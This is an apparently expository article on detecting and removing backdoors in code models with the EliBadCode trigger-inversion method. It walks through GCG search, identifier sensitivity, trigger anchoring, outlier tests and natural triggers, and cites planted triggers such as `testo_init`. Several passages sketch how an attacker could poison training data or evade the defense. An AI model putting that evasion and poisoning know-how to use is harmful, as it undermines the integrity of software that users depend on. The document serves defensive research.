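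Other passages suggest the opposite. Sun and colleagues find that most of their clean samples have only a few positions. If every occurrence counted, even the short function above would have twelve, and real C functions would often have dozens. These low counts fit better with counting each distinct name once, in which case replacing a name would naturally mean replacing it everywhere, but the paper doesn't settle the question.

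Whether the code compiles matters less to the defender than to the attacker, whose triggered code has to be useful to somebody. The model never compiles anything, so an inverted trigger can activate the backdoor even in a program that doesn't compile. That is enough for later training to break the link between the trigger and the backdoor behavior.

The number of times the changed name appears could still affect how well the search imitates the attack. CodePoisoner changes the function's name, which usually appears once in the function's own text, so replacing one occurrence matches the attack exactly. BadCode can attach its token to a variable, which may appear many times. If the search inserts its candidate only once, the model receives a weaker signal than it did in training. A sequence that works when inserted once should also work when it appears more often, but the search may take longer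 to find it.

A recovered sequence of tokens can also change when it is written as a name. Sun and colleagues print one sequence as `evalCodeoOpenraught`, with the tokens run together, while Chen and colleagues join theirs with underscores. Both forms are legal names, but a tokenizer may split the name differently from the sequence the search found, and the underscores add characters for the model to read. A defender who plans to write the name into programs should measure the loss again with the name in its final form.

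Names are the easiest part of a program to search. A program will compile with any name that is legal, used consistently and not already taken, so a defender can try thousands of names in the same place. Chen and colleagues point out that loops, indentation and other structures must satisfy the parser and the type checker, and that existing gradient methods cannot vary them step by step.

### Triggers and adversarial perturbations

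Even when the search is limited to legal names, a sequence with a low loss might be an ordinary adversarial perturbation unrelated to the backdoor, rather than one close to the attacker's trigger.

Sun and colleagues treat a backdoor trigger as an adversarial perturbation that training has made unusually robust. A planted trigger should work in almost any program and at almost any identifier because the model has learned to respond to it. An ordinary perturbation depends more on the surrounding code and may stop working when moved elsewhere.

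They illustrate this with one defective function and a backdoored defect detector. They first used EliBadCode's search algorithm to optimise a perturbation, `evalCodeoOpenraught`, at the position of the function's first identifier. They then inserted the perturbation and the true trigger, `testo_init`, separately at each identifier position and recorded the model's output. The trigger made the model output "non-defective" at every position, while the perturbation did so only at some, such as the first, third and eighth.

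CodePoisoner always used `testo_init` as a function name, but the backdoor also worked when the trigger replaced a variable. The model had therefore not learned to react to it only as a function name.

The comparison favours the trigger. Sun and colleagues optimised the perturbation for a single position, so it isn't surprising that it often failed elsewhere, while the model learned to respond to `testo_init` over a whole training run on poisoned data. A stricter test would compare the trigger with a universal adversarial perturbation, which is optimised to work across many programs and positions. EliBadCode's own search is closer to producing one, since it has to find a single sequence that works on 30 samples at once.

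Chen and colleagues distinguish natural triggers from universal perturbations by their origin. A universal perturbation is an artificial pattern that exploits the model's sensitivity and need not resemble anything in the data, whereas a natural trigger reflects an accidental association in the training data. To support this distinction, they removed single tokens from triggers found in clean models. One code-search trigger was `align_FN_loads_sam_filename`, and `filename` is unusually common in code paired with the target word. Removing `filename` raised the ANR from 30.99% to 40.86%, so the trigger lost much of its effect. Removing tokens without such an association generally changed little.

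This is reasonable evidence that some of these sequences depend on patterns in the data. But it doesn't give the defender a reliable test, because the search finds both kinds by minimising the same loss, and part of a sequence's effect may come from each. Robustness is also a matter of degree. Chen and colleagues ran EliBadCode's search, including its choice of insensitive positions, on clean models and in one case found a sequence with an ASR of 73.82%.

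### Choosing a position in each program

If perturbations work mainly at certain identifiers, a defender can search at the others to reduce the chance of finding such perturbations. Sun and colleagues look for identifiers whose names normally have little influence on the model's answer. A sequence that can flip the answer at one of these identifiers is therefore more likely to be a trigger.

For each clean sample, they feed the program to the suspect model and compute the loss for its correct label. They then make one copy for each identifier, put the placeholder in that identifier's place, and compute the loss again. The sensitivity of an identifier is the absolute difference between the two losses:

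$$d_i = \left|\,\ell(f_{\theta^*}(s),y) - \ell(f_{\theta^*}(s_i^m),y)\,\right|$$

Here $s$ is the original program, $y$ is its correct label, and $s_i^m$ is the copy with the $i$-th identifier masked. The search uses the copy with the smallest difference and replaces its placeholder with the candidate trigger.

Suppose a function is defective and the model gives that label a probability of 0.70. The function has four identifiers, and masking each one gives these (invented) results:

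| Masked identifier | Probability of "defective" | Loss | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.70 | 0.36 | |
| `read_packet` | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| `buf` | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| `i` | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| `len` | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

The search would use the position of `len`. Masking `i` makes the model more confident in the correct answer, but the method still counts this as sensitivity because it uses the absolute change. The function's name matters most here, and a search at that position could probably flip the answer with many names.

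The candidate trigger stays the same across samples, but the chosen position may be a loop counter in one program and a parameter in another. This variation may help the search for a reason unrelated to sensitivity. A sequence that only works as a function name will fail on most samples, so the search should favour sequences that work in many roles, as `testo_init` did.

The calculation takes little compute. With 30 samples for each of two classes and ten identifiers per sample, the model processes 660 programs. The search that follows processes about 384,000, with 64 candidates, 100 rounds, 30 samples and two target labels.

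An attacker could try to exploit the choice of position. The method assumes that the trigger works in every position, but Sun and colleagues checked this for only one trigger, which its attacker had not tried to restrict to certain positions. An attacker who controls the training could add correctly labelled samples with `testo_init` as a variable name, much as the SOS attack does with partial triggers, so that the backdoor responds only to function names. If the least sensitive identifier in most samples is then a variable, the search will test positions where the trigger has no effect. The tests with longer triggers don't cover this kind of attack.

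### The effect on speed and on the final result

Sun and colleagues compared positions of different sensitivity on a backdoored CodeBERT defect detector. When they inserted the candidate trigger at each sample's least sensitive identifier, the search found an effective trigger after 25 rounds. The search took longer at more sensitive positions, and at some of them it had found none after 100 rounds.

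They also ran the method without choosing the position. The search then needed 52 rounds instead of 25 to get close to `testo_init`, but the repaired model had the same accuracy and the same ASR of 0.24% either way (see the table of ablations). They don't say where the search inserted its candidates in this run. Presumably it didn't use one of the worst positions, since those gave no effective trigger in 100 rounds.

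In this test, choosing the position sped up the search but did not improve the final result. However, the published algorithm always completes a fixed number of rounds, which Sun and colleagues set to 100. Both 25 and 52 rounds fall within that limit, so a defender saves time only by lowering the limit or stopping early.

Choosing suitable positions may matter more for models that are harder to search. On CodeT5, 50 rounds were too few in some scenarios even with the best positions, while 100 were enough. If skipping this step doubled the rounds needed on CodeT5 too, those searches would need between 100 and 200, and some would run out of rounds before finding the trigger. Sun and colleagues ran the ablation only on CodeBERT, where the search needed fewer rounds than it was allowed.

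## The gradient-guided search for trigger tokens, step by step

Once the defender has a list of legal tokens and a position in each clean sample, EliBadCode searches for the trigger with an algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Zou and colleagues developed GCG in 2023 to find text that makes a chatbot comply with a harmful request. Sun and colleagues borrowed it because both problems call for a short sequence of tokens that pushes a model towards a chosen output. "Coordinate" means that GCG changes one token of the sequence at a time, and "greedy" means that it takes whichever tested change helps most, without planning ahead.

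### One round of the search

The defender runs the search once for each possible target label. When the target label is "non-defective", the clean samples should be defective functions, because the aim is to change how the model classifies them. The published algorithm describes the samples as already having the target label, but then there would be no classifications to flip, and elsewhere Sun and colleagues describe the search as flipping the classification of defective functions.

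The search starts from five random tokens and repeats these steps:

1. Write the current trigger as a one-hot matrix, a table with one row for each position and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row has a single 1, in the column of the token that currently fills the position, and zeros elsewhere.
2. Turn the matrix into embeddings, put them at the chosen position in every clean sample, and run the model to get the mean loss for the target label.
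3. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to every entry in the matrix, including the zeros.
4. For each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens whose entries have the most negative gradients.
5. Make $r$ copies of the current trigger. In each copy, pick one position at random and replace its token with a random token from that position's shortlist.
6. Insert each of these candidates into the clean samples, measure the loss, and keep the candidate with the lowest loss as the trigger for the next round.

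The gradient in step 3 is cheap because one pass back through the network scores every possible swap. If $o_{ij}$ is the matrix entry for position $i$ and token $c_j$, and $e(c_j)$ is that token's embedding, the embedding at position $i$ and the gradient are

$$e_i = \sum_j o_{ij}\,e(c_j), \qquad G_{ij} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_{ij}} = g_i \cdot e(c_j)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$. The network has to compute only the five vectors $g_1,\dots,g_5$. After that, scoring a token takes one dot product. For a swap from token $a$ to token $b$ at position $i$, the predicted change in the loss is

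$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx G_{ib} - G_{ia}$$

The term $G_{ia}$ is the same for every replacement at that position, so ranking tokens by $G_{ib}$ alone gives the same order.

### Why the search also measures real losses

The formula for $\Delta\mathcal{L}$ is accurate only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large change, so a token with a good score may do nothing and one with a mediocre score may activate the backdoor.

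The scores are still good enough to narrow the choice of swaps. With the Java list of 15,838 tokens, a five-token trigger has 79,190 possible single swaps. Measuring the loss of each on 30 samples would take about 2.4 million runs of the model per round. EliBadCode measures 64 candidates, which takes 1,920 runs. If the time grew in proportion, a search that takes 23 to 53 minutes would take roughly three to six weeks without the shortlist.

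Each candidate contains only one swap because each score estimates the effect of changing one token while the other four stay the same. Two swaps that each lower the loss may not lower it when combined.

### A toy example

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only five tokens, and an attacker has planted the trigger `testo`, made of the tokens `test` and `o`. The defender searches for a two-token trigger with $k=2$ and $r=4$, using a single clean sample. The numbers in this example are invented.

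The search starts with `get`, `tmp`. The model gives the target label a probability of 0.10, which is a loss of 2.30. The gradient with respect to the one-hot matrix is:

| Position | `test` | `o` | `get` | `Info` | `tmp` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (now `get`) | −0.9 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 (now `tmp`) | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0.2 |

The shortlist for position 1 is `test` and `Info`, and for position 2 it is `Info` and `o`. That allows four different swaps, and suppose the four random draws happen to produce each of them once. The predicted loss for `test`, `tmp` is 2.30 + (−0.9 − 0.1) = 1.30. The others follow in the same way:

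| Candidate | Predicted loss | Real loss | Probability of target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `test`, `tmp` | 1.30 | 1.61 | 0.20 |
| `Info`, `tmp` | 1.60 | 2.41 | 0.09 |
| `get`, `Info` | 1.40 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| `get`, `o` | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.30 |

The search keeps `get`, `o`, although its predicted loss tied for the worst. In the next round it computes a new gradient from that pair. If `test` is again on the shortlist for position 1, one of the candidates may be `test`, `o`, which has a probability of 0.98 and a loss of 0.02.

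With $k=1$, the shortlist for position 2 would have held only `Info`, and the search would not have tried `o` in this round.

### How so few candidates can be enough

For each target label, EliBadCode measures 6,400 candidates, roughly one in $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ of the five-token sequences that the Java list allows. The search can still succeed because it doesn't need to find all the tokens at once. If `test` alone lowers the loss a little, the search can keep it and look for `o` afterwards. The choices at the five positions then add up to 79,190 instead of multiplying to $10^{21}$. If the loss stays flat until every token is in place, however, the gradient gives no guidance and the search is little better than guessing. Ordinary poisoning seems to produce models that react to parts of a trigger. An attacker can remove this signal by training the model to ignore incomplete triggers, as in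 the SOS attack on text models.

The main settings also affect whether the search comes across the right token:

| Setting | Value | What Sun and colleagues found when they changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist length, $k$ | 64 | If shorter, the shortlist can miss the trigger's tokens. If longer, the search is less likely to draw them. |
| Candidates per round, $r$ | 64 | With fewer, the search is less likely to draw the right token. With more, each round takes longer. |
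| Rounds | 100 | With 50, the search fails in some CodeT5 scenarios. |
| Clean samples | 30 per class | With fewer than 20, the search doesn't recover the correct trigger. |

A larger $k$ makes any particular swap less likely to be tested in a given round. With $k = 64$, five shortlists give 320 possible swaps, and the search makes 64 random draws from them. A particular useful swap has about an 18% chance of being drawn in one round, and about an 86% chance over ten rounds if it stays on the shortlist. Doubling $k$ to 128 cuts the chance per round to about 10%. Halving it to 32 raises the chance to about 33%, provided the useful token is still on the shorter list.

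These odds help explain why the search takes more rounds than the trigger has tokens. If every starting token is wrong, the search needs at least four rounds to build a four-token trigger. On the CodeBERT defect detector, it took 25 rounds to get close to `testo_init`.

Step 6 of the published algorithm also has a small weakness. It chooses the next trigger only from the new candidates, so it can replace a good trigger with a worse one. The trigger survives a round unchanged only if one of the random swaps happens to replace a token with itself. Even when all five current tokens are on their own shortlists, that happens in only about 64% of rounds. This may do little harm in practice, because some positions usually hold tokens that don't matter, and the search can change one of those with almost no effect on the trigger's performance. It would matter more for a trigger that needs all five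 positions. Saving the best trigger found so far would fix the problem without any extra runs of the model.

### Clean samples and running time

The number of clean samples matters because a sequence has to work on all of them. With only a few programs, the search can find a sequence that flips the model's output for reasons specific to those programs, much like an ordinary adversarial perturbation. Using more programs makes this less likely. Sun and colleagues found that larger samples gave more precise triggers in fewer rounds, and that 30 gave the best result. Their server could not handle more than 30, so the best number may be higher.

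Finding 20 to 30 correctly labelled programs per class is a modest requirement for a defender. However, the sample test covered fewer scenarios than the 27 in the main results, and a weaker backdoor might require more programs.

The search took 26 minutes on CodeT5 for defect detection and 53 minutes for clone detection, where each input contains two pieces of code. DBS was much faster. Sun and colleagues consider the extra time acceptable because a defender searches each model only once, before using it, and training takes far longer. That is reasonable for two labels, but the time grows in proportion to the number of labels, so a classifier with 100 labels would need 50 times as long, or roughly one to two days.

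### Removing tokens that do nothing

BadCode's trigger, `rb`, has two letters and therefore at most two tokens, so at least three of the five tokens the search returns are not part of the trigger. Sun and colleagues call these noise tokens. They have little effect on the backdoor, but they are often ordinary parts of identifiers.

An early version of the paper by Sun and colleagues gives an example. The search returned `Test`, `o`, `Info`, `Create` and `Float`, of which only `Test` and `o` mattered. Trigger anchoring finds the tokens that matter by removing each one in turn from the full trigger and measuring the loss again. If the loss changes by more than 0.15, the token stays. The losses below are invented:

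| Token removed | Loss | Change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.02 | | |
| `Test` | 3.00 | 2.98 | keep |
| `o` | 0.80 | 0.78 | keep |
| `Info` | 0.05 | 0.03 | drop |
| `Create` | 0.03 | 0.01 | drop |
| `Float` | 0.02 | 0.00 | drop |

With a threshold of 0.15, if the full trigger gives the target label a probability of 0.98, a token stays when removing it lowers the probability below about 0.84. Sun and colleagues chose the value after plotting how much the loss changed for useful and useless tokens in backdoored models of all three architectures. The two groups were far apart, so the exact value probably matters little for triggers like these. The procedure is also very quick, because computing six losses on 30 samples takes 180 runs of the model.

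The ablation on the CodeBERT defect detector also included a run without anchoring. The ASR after repair was slightly lower, at 0.08% instead of 0.24%, but accuracy fell from 62.57% to 60.98%. On the test functions containing the noise tokens, accuracy was only 54.92%, not much better than guessing between two labels. With anchoring, accuracy stayed close to that of the unrepaired model on both the full test set and this subset.

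Accuracy probably drops because unlearning changes how the model responds to everything in the inverted trigger. If `Info` and `Create` are in it, the retrained model also responds differently to ordinary names such as `getInfo` or `CreateFile`. Overall accuracy falls by only 1.6 percentage points, but the damage mostly affects programs that use those words, so a defender who checks only overall accuracy could miss it.

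Anchoring can go wrong when the trigger contains the same useful token twice, which can happen because the search may fill two positions with `rb`. Removing either copy alone barely changes the loss, so the procedure drops both, and the remaining trigger would have no effect. A defender can avoid this by removing one token at a time and remeasuring the loss before deciding on the next. Measuring the loss of the final, shortened trigger would also help, but the published algorithm doesn't do this. The good results on BadCode suggest that the problem was at least not common in the tests.

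The test also uses the absolute change in the loss, so it keeps a token whose removal makes the trigger work much better, even though a defender would want to drop it. This should be rare after a successful search, because the search has had many chances to replace a token that raises the loss.

### How close the result is to the true trigger

Sun and colleagues compared the inverted triggers with `testo_init` using edit distance and BLEU. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into the other, so lower is better. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts how many short runs of symbols two texts share and penalises a result shorter than the reference. Identical texts score 100.

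| Method | Edit distance, defect detection | Edit distance, clone detection | BLEU, defect detection | BLEU, clone detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | 19 | 14 | 9.27 | 8.20 |
| EliBadCode without anchoring | 16 | 14 | 19.62 | 23.30 |
| EliBadCode | 6 | 5 | 29.56 | 36.79 |

Much of the gap in edit distance comes from length. `testo_init` has ten characters, so an empty string would have an edit distance of 10 and beat DBS on both tasks. On clone detection, EliBadCode without anchoring has the same edit distance as DBS. The difference of nine between DBS and the full method therefore comes from cutting off the extra tokens, which DBS does not do. BLEU is better evidence that the search itself is more accurate, because EliBadCode scores more than twice as high as DBS even without anchoring.

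The clone-detection figures also give a good idea of what the search found. The string `testo` is five insertions away from the attacker's name, `testo_init`. If BLEU is computed letter by letter, every run of one to four letters in `testo` also occurs in `testo_init`, so only the length penalty lowers the score, which is $100 \times e^{1-10/5} = 36.79$. Both numbers match the table exactly. Sun and colleagues don't print this trigger, and another five-character piece such as `_init` would give the same figures, but the search very probably recovered half of the attacker's name with no wrong characters. No single piece of `testo_init` gives the defect-detection figures, so that trigger probably included some wrong characters.

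An inverted trigger can therefore work like the true one without being the same string. Neither measure shows this directly, because both compare spelling, while the model works with token embeddings. `Test` and `test` differ only in capitalization but are separate tokens, and `Test` worked in the five-token example above. Training on ordinary code has probably given the two tokens similar embeddings, so a backdoor planted with one also responds to the other. A trigger that shares no letters with `testo_init` could in principle work too, and it would be just as useful for unlearning if the model processed it in the same way.

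The model may not process the substitute trigger in the same way as the original, because research on images shows that a substitute can work and still be a poor guide to the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) generated alternative triggers for backdoored image classifiers, then retrained the models on correctly labeled images containing those triggers. After retraining, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, stayed above 95% for three kinds of attack. For a fourth, it fell nearly to chance on CIFAR-10 but remained high on CIFAR-100, which has more labels. The paper argues that a backdoor occupies a broad region of the model's internal representations, so blocking one route into that region leaves others that a new search can find.

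EliBadCode does much better on code models. One plausible reason is that its inverted triggers contain pieces of the attacker's name, whereas an alternative image trigger may have nothing in common with the original pattern. Sun and colleagues show that the attacker's own name no longer works on the repaired models, but they do not report running a second search on them, so some other name might still activate the backdoor.

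### Searching for the query word as well

In code search, the defender has to find the attacker's target word as well as the trigger, and there are too many possible words to run a separate search for each. EliBadCode instead searches for the target word's tokens along with the trigger's.

The clean samples are now 30 pairs of queries and matching code. The search starts with a random trigger and a random target word of one or more tokens. In every round, it puts the trigger into the code and the target word into the queries. The loss is low when the model rates the changed query and code as a good match. The search computes the gradient for two one-hot matrices, one for the trigger and one for the target word, and uses it to shortlist replacements for both. It then measures the loss of the candidates as before. The paper only outlines this version and leaves the full algorithm to the project's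 website, so it doesn't explain, for example, how the search divides its swaps between the trigger and the target word.

If the target word can be any single CodeBERT token, the extra position raises the number of combinations from about $10^{21}$ to about $5 \times 10^{25}$. The search is also harder because the backdoor needs both `rb` in the code and the target word, here "file", in the query. While the search has the wrong target word, `rb` has little effect, so the gradient barely favors it. The same is true of "file" while the trigger is wrong. A related word such as "path" might activate the backdoor weakly and give the search a place to start, but the paper doesn't examine this.

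The joint search took 32 minutes on CodeBERT, 26 minutes on CodeT5 and 51 minutes on UniXcoder, within the range for the classification tasks. Because the number of rounds is fixed, these times show only that each round takes about as long as in those tasks, not that the search settled on the right answer equally fast.

The joint search can also easily go wrong on a code-search model, which is supposed to match words in queries with related names in code. If the search puts "matrix" in every query and `matrix` in every function, any good model will rate the two as more similar, with or without a backdoor. This pair could have a fairly low loss, and unlearning it would weaken an association that the model needs. Chen and colleagues found a similar link in the Python data without any poisoning, where `filename` raised the rank of code for queries about files.

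Sun and colleagues don't list the target words their search recovered, so it is hard to tell how often it found "file". But the full repair moved triggered snippets to about 25% of the way down the list, while further training on clean samples alone moved them only to between 15% and 16%. The recovered pairs must therefore have been somehow connected to the planted backdoor, even if the search did not return the exact word or trigger.

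## Telling a backdoored model from a clean one

The search returns a best sequence for every label it tries, whether or not the model has a backdoor. On a clean defect detector, it still ends after 100 rounds with one sequence for "defective" and one for "non-defective". The defender then has to decide whether either sequence indicates a backdoor.

Sun and colleagues decide whether a model is backdoored by comparing the final loss of the search for each label, which should be far lower for an infected label than for the others. Their method, EliBadCode, runs an outlier test on these losses. If the test flags a label, EliBadCode passes the sequence found for that label to trigger anchoring. Otherwise, it treats the model as clean.

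With this rule, a failed search can make a backdoored model look clean. For example, a defender who stopped after 50 rounds on CodeT5 might have seen two similar losses and accepted the model as clean.

### The outlier test

The test comes from Neural Cleanse, where Wang and colleagues applied it to trigger sizes. It measures how far each value lies from the median, relative to how far the values usually lie from it. If $L_i$ is the loss for label $i$, then

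$$M = \operatorname{median}(L_i), \qquad \text{MAD} = \operatorname{median}(|L_i - M|), \qquad I_i = \frac{|L_i - M|}{1.4826 \cdot \text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, and $I_i$ is the anomaly index. For values that follow a bell curve, 1.4826 times the MAD is about one standard deviation, so an index of 2 means about two standard deviations from the median. Wang and colleagues flag a label when its index is above 2 and its value is below the median, since an unusually high value only means that the label is hard to reach.

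Suppose a classifier has ten labels and the searches end with these (invented) losses: 0.05, 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4, 2.5, 2.7 and 3.0. The median is 2.25 and the MAD is 0.25. The first label has an index of 2.20 / (1.4826 × 0.25) = 5.9, so the test flags it. The last label has an index of 2.02, but the test doesn't flag it because its loss is above the median.

Using medians makes the test less sensitive to extreme values. With an ordinary mean and standard deviation, the first label would be only 2.7 standard deviations away, because its own extreme value inflates the standard deviation. A median stays within the range of the normal values as long as fewer than half of the values are abnormal. This fits Sun and colleagues' assumption that the attacker leaves most labels uninfected.

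### Why the test fails with two labels

Defect detection and clone detection have only two labels each. Call their losses $a$ and $b$, with $a$ the smaller. The median of two numbers is their midpoint, so both lie at the same distance from it:

$$|a - M| = |b - M| = \frac{b-a}{2}$$

The MAD is the median of these two equal distances, which is again $(b-a)/2$. Both labels therefore get the same index:

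$$I_a = I_b = \frac{(b-a)/2}{1.4826\,(b-a)/2} = \frac{1}{1.4826} \approx 0.67$$

The standard test can't flag any two-label model, however obvious its backdoor, because the losses cancel out of the index. A model with losses of 0.01 and 5 gets the same two indices as a model with losses of 2.0 and 2.1, both below the cut-off of 2. If the two losses are equal, the index is zero divided by zero. The assumption that most labels are uninfected also fails, since one infected label out of two is half.

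With three labels, the test can flag one, but it still isn't reliable. The MAD of three values is the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring values. Losses of 0.02, 2.0 and 2.1 give the lowest label an index of 13.4, while losses of 0.02, 2.0 and 3.0 give it 1.3. The suspicious label has the same loss in both cases, but the result depends on how close together the losses of the two harmless labels are.

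Sun and colleagues don't say what rule they use instead. One line of their algorithm runs outlier detection on the losses and triggers, and they cite Neural Cleanse for the method. They give no formula, no cut-off and no variant for two labels. Elsewhere they write that the target label is the one whose loss is much smaller than every other label's, without saying how much smaller. The first version of their paper omits the same details. A defender who wants to reproduce the decision would have to look for the rule in their released code.

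Choosing the target label is much easier than deciding whether a backdoor exists. If the defender already knows that a model has a backdoor, they can pick the label with the lower loss and start the repair. In a model of unknown origin, one label will have the lower loss even if the model is clean, so the defender needs a rule for how low the loss must be to indicate a backdoor.

An outlier test does not work for code search, because the joint search for the trigger and the target word ends with a single loss and there are no others to compare it with. The paper gives no other rule for deciding whether a code search model is backdoored.

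### The test on 24 models

Sun and colleagues tested whether EliBadCode can tell backdoored models from clean ones, using 18 backdoored and 6 clean models. They report no false positives for EliBadCode and a 50% false positive rate for DBS. They also write that EliBadCode effectively distinguishes the two kinds of model, but they don't give a separate count of missed backdoors.

The paper doesn't list the 24 models, but the count fits the two classification tasks. Three architectures on two tasks would make six clean models, and three attacks on each would make 18 backdoored ones. If that is the breakdown, the test included no code-search models.

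Six clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the method wrongly flags a share $p$ of clean models, the chance that it flags none of six is $(1-p)^6$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/6} \approx 0.39$$

A method that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would therefore still pass this test one time in twenty, so at the 95% level the result rules out only false-alarm rates above 39%. To lower that limit to 10%, Sun and colleagues would have needed to test 29 clean models without a false alarm, and to lower it to 5%, 59.

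The comparison with DBS is also weak evidence that EliBadCode raises fewer false alarms. DBS wrongly flagged three of the six clean models, and EliBadCode flagged none. If the two methods were equally prone to false alarms and disagreed on three models, there would be a one in eight chance that all three disagreements favoured EliBadCode. DBS's result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

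This uncertainty matters most to someone who screens many models. Suppose a defender checks 1,000 models from a public platform where 1% of models have a backdoor, using a method that detects every backdoored model. If the false positive rate is 10%, the defender flags 10 backdoored models and 99 clean ones. If the rate is 39%, the defender flags 386 clean ones.

A false alarm does little harm if the defender's only response is to repair the model. Sun and colleagues ran the unlearning step on clean models, using the sequences their search had found. Accuracy in defect detection fell by 0.11 points on CodeBERT, 0.99 on CodeT5 and 0.89 on UniXcoder. The F1 score in clone detection rose by 1.5 to 2.8 points, probably because the models got extra training, and code-search quality stayed the same. Sun and colleagues conclude that a wrong decision does no real harm to the model's normal performance.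 These tests support that conclusion and suggest that a cautious defender could repair every model without first deciding whether it is backdoored. The decision matters more if the defender would discard the model or accuse its supplier.

### Names that fool clean models

In June 2026, Chen and colleagues, including eight of EliBadCode's ten developers, published a study of what EliBadCode's search finds in unpoisoned models. They fine-tuned CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder on clean data and searched each for natural triggers, leaving out trigger anchoring and unlearning.

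They searched in both directions in defect detection. The more dangerous direction makes the model classify defective functions as non-defective. The table gives the attack success rates and, for comparison, those of the planted trigger `testo_init` in the EliBadCode experiments.

| Model | Natural trigger, towards "defective" | Natural trigger, towards "non-defective" | Planted trigger, towards "non-defective" |
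|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 18.12% | 57.18% | 100% |
| CodeT5 | 2.84% | 9.94% | 98.64% |
| UniXcoder | 62.30% | 73.82% | 98.48% |

A single name makes UniXcoder change its answer on nearly three out of four functions that it had classified as defective. The results don't support the idea that weaker detectors are generally easier to fool, since UniXcoder was the most accurate of the three, at 65.6%, and CodeT5 the least, at 60.4%.

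In code search the target words were "file" and "data", and the table gives the ANR.

| Model | Natural trigger, "file" | Natural trigger, "data" | Planted trigger, "file" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 23.59% | 30.86% | 10.04% |
| CodeT5 | 24.56% | 31.56% | 9.50% |
| UniXcoder | 26.45% | 26.59% | 9.11% |

Chen and colleagues write that they used code from the upper 50% of the list, so its starting position is unclear, as in the EliBadCode experiments. It more likely started near the middle, because the average ANR was 48.7% after they retrained the models to ignore the triggers. If so, the natural triggers moved code from about the middle to about a quarter of the way down the list, and the planted trigger moved it to about a tenth of the way down.

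Natural triggers are much weaker in tasks where a model writes text or code, with average success rates below 6% on CodeBERT. The study doesn't cover clone detection, so it doesn't show how often clean clone detectors respond to such names.

The planted and natural rates aren't fully comparable because the planted ones come from the attacker's own trigger and the natural ones come from a search. A defender would compare search results in both kinds of model, but neither study reports how often the recovered sequence fools a backdoored model before the repair. That sequence may succeed less often than `testo_init` does.

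### Planted and natural triggers inside the model

Chen and colleagues also measured how the two kinds of trigger change CodeBERT's internal representations. They took 1,000 functions from the defect-detection data, recorded the model's representation of each one at all 12 layers with and without a trigger, and measured the average distance between the two versions.

| Layer | Planted trigger | Natural trigger |
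|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 1.08 | 1.80 |
| 8 | 6.66 | 1.94 |
| 12 | 7.82 | 2.82 |

In the first seven layers, the planted trigger has a smaller effect than a natural trigger, perhaps because its name is shorter than the natural trigger's five tokens. The planted trigger's effect grows sixfold between layers 7 and 8 and then stays large, while the natural trigger's effect grows gradually. In two-dimensional plots of the deeper layers, programs with the planted trigger form a separate cluster, while programs with a natural trigger remain mixed in with clean ones.

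Chen and colleagues conclude that natural triggers are harder to detect from a model's representations. That is right if the defender wants to find every harmful name, but the result is encouraging for a defender who wants to know whether somebody planted a backdoor, because a jump in the later layers could help separate planted triggers from natural ones. The defender could insert the recovered sequence into some clean programs and check for such a jump before deciding.

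The evidence for this check comes from one architecture and one task. Part of the difference may come from the success rates, since a trigger that changes the answer on nearly every function is likely to move the average representation further than one that often fails. An attacker who controls training could also hide the backdoor by penalising large shifts.

### What natural triggers mean for the threshold

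When a model has two labels, a defender can use a relative rule, which flags the model if one loss is far below the other, or an absolute rule, which flags it if either loss is very low. Both rules could wrongly flag some of the clean models above. CodeBERT was much easier to push towards "non-defective" than towards "defective" (57% against 18%), which is the kind of imbalance a relative rule is meant to detect. UniXcoder was easy to push in both directions, so a relative rule probably wouldn't flag it, but an absolute rule with a loose cut-off would. Neither rule would flag CodeT5.

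The two studies can still both be right if EliBadCode's actual cut-off is strict. With two labels, a program that keeps its old label gives the target label a probability of at most one half, so it adds at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the total loss. A sequence with success rate $\text{ASR}$ therefore has a mean loss of at least

$$(1 - \text{ASR}) \times 0.69$$

on the programs where the defender measures it. For UniXcoder's strongest natural trigger this is 0.18, and for CodeBERT's it is 0.30. The true loss could be much higher. Training on poisoned data pushes the loss of a planted trigger towards zero, so a cut-off of, say, 0.1 would pass all six of these searches and still catch a backdoor whose trigger the search had recovered well.

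Using the loss to tell a backdoored model from a clean one only works if the defender measures it on new programs. The search picks a sequence because it works on its 30 samples, so the loss on those samples will be lower than on others. The defender has many more clean programs than the search uses, and can count how many new ones change label when the sequence is inserted. Suppose the defender flags a model when at least 28 of 30 new programs change. A natural trigger that works on 74% of programs would meet this threshold less than 1% of the time, while a recovered trigger that works on 98% would meet it about 98% of the time.

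An attacker could also evade strict rules by accepting a success rate well below 100%. A planted name that makes a defect detector miss 70% of defective functions would still be useful to the attacker, and its success rate alone would not distinguish it from UniXcoder's natural trigger. AFRAIDOOR may also be hard to detect because it gives each program different names, and one recovered sequence has to stand in for all of them.

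The highest natural rate, 74%, comes from only six searches, and other clean models may have stronger triggers. Because CodeT5 and UniXcoder differ so much, a better threshold would come from clean models with the same architecture as the suspect model, trained on the same kind of data. The defender could run the search on several of these and flag the suspect model only if its result falls well outside their range.

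### Where natural triggers come from

Chen and colleagues suspected that natural triggers come from accidental associations in the training data. To test this in code search, they counted how often each code token appears together with a given target word in the training pairs. They then turned each token's share into a z-score:

$$z_t = \frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

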